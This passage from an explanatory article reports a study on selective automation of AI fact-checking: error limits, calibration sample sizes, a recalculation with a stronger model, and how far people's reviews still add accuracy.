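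Trusting the verifier would have required less human work but been less safe. Automating answers after three consecutive scores of at least 0.9 covered 86.9% of the questions, with an error rate of 8.2%. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores eliminated the errors but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

The number of judgements needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, the method needed 600 judgements to reach its automation target reliably when the true rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. On a harder set of financial questions, it approved nothing at a limit of 5%, even with 800 judgements. One rule had an error rate of 1.5% in the calibration data, but there were too few judgements to prove it was safe.

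An error limit also doesn't account for how accurate people are. At a score of 0.81 in fact-checking, the AI is right 81% of the time and people 79%. Under a 5% limit, those statements would go to people, who make slightly more mistakes than the AI.

### Recalculating with a stronger AI

Better AI doesn't move the thresholds if people's accuracy at each calibrated score stays the same. It moves cases across them, because more scores lie near 0 and 1. Agarwal and colleagues used this to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They kept the human accuracy curve from the first stage of their experiment and recalculated each policy on 5,000 statements:

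| AI and source of its scores | AI alone | Full review, score shown | Selective automation, score shown | Share people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probabilities | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated probabilities | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probabilities | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, stated probabilities | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

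With Sol and web search, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would hardly improve the result. Selective automation would beat the AI alone by about 0.4 points before rounding, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o.

The gain is smaller with Sol than with GPT-4o because people decide less than a third as many statements and add less on each one. With GPT-4o, they add about 5 correct answers per 100 statements they review (2.3/45.5). With Sol, they add about 3 (0.4/13.9), because most of the statements they receive have scores close to 0.33 or 0.69, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. One extra correct answer with Sol would take about 35 reviews, or 26 minutes of work at 45 seconds each.

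The share of statements that people decide is a poor measure of how much people are needed. People would decide fewer statements if the AI used GPT-4o's stated probabilities instead of its token probabilities, even though the stated probabilities make the AI less accurate.

### How far to trust the recalculation

Nobody in the experiment worked with Sol, so the calculation extends the stability assumption from a change of policy to a change of AI. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the same conditions would justify both uses of the assumption. One of these conditions is that people's evidence is independent of the AI's, given the truth.

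That condition is much less plausible for an AI with web search. GPT-4o couldn't look anything up, so people who searched often found information it didn't have. Sol can read the same pages they can. If it has searched and still gives a score of 0.5, the pages may not settle the question, and a person who reads them may do little better than guess. People's accuracy at that score could then be well below 62%, and even the 0.4-point gain would be an overestimate.

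Other errors could shift the predictions in either direction. People who know that an AI is very accurate might follow its confident scores more often, which would make full review less harmful than predicted. Sol may also be more capable than its stated probabilities show, as GPT-4o was. On the other hand, Sol might have found the database of correct answers online, although its many apparent errors suggest that it didn't rely on the database.

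In the audit of 20 disagreements between Sol and the database, 12 of the database's labels were wrong or ambiguous. If the same proportion holds for all of the 13.6% of statements that Sol apparently got wrong, its actual error rate is about 5.4%, though with only 20 statements audited, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.6% to 8.7%. Faulty labels would then affect about 8% of all statements, far more than the 0.4% on which people supposedly make the difference, so the calculation can't establish whether people would improve on Sol.

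A designer can check part of this without repeating the experiment. If people are still right 62% of the time when the new AI gives a score of 0.5, about 105 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting that people do better than chance. Confirming a 3-point advantage near the thresholds, where most of Sol's uncertain statements lie, would take about 1,500 judgements and more reliable labels.
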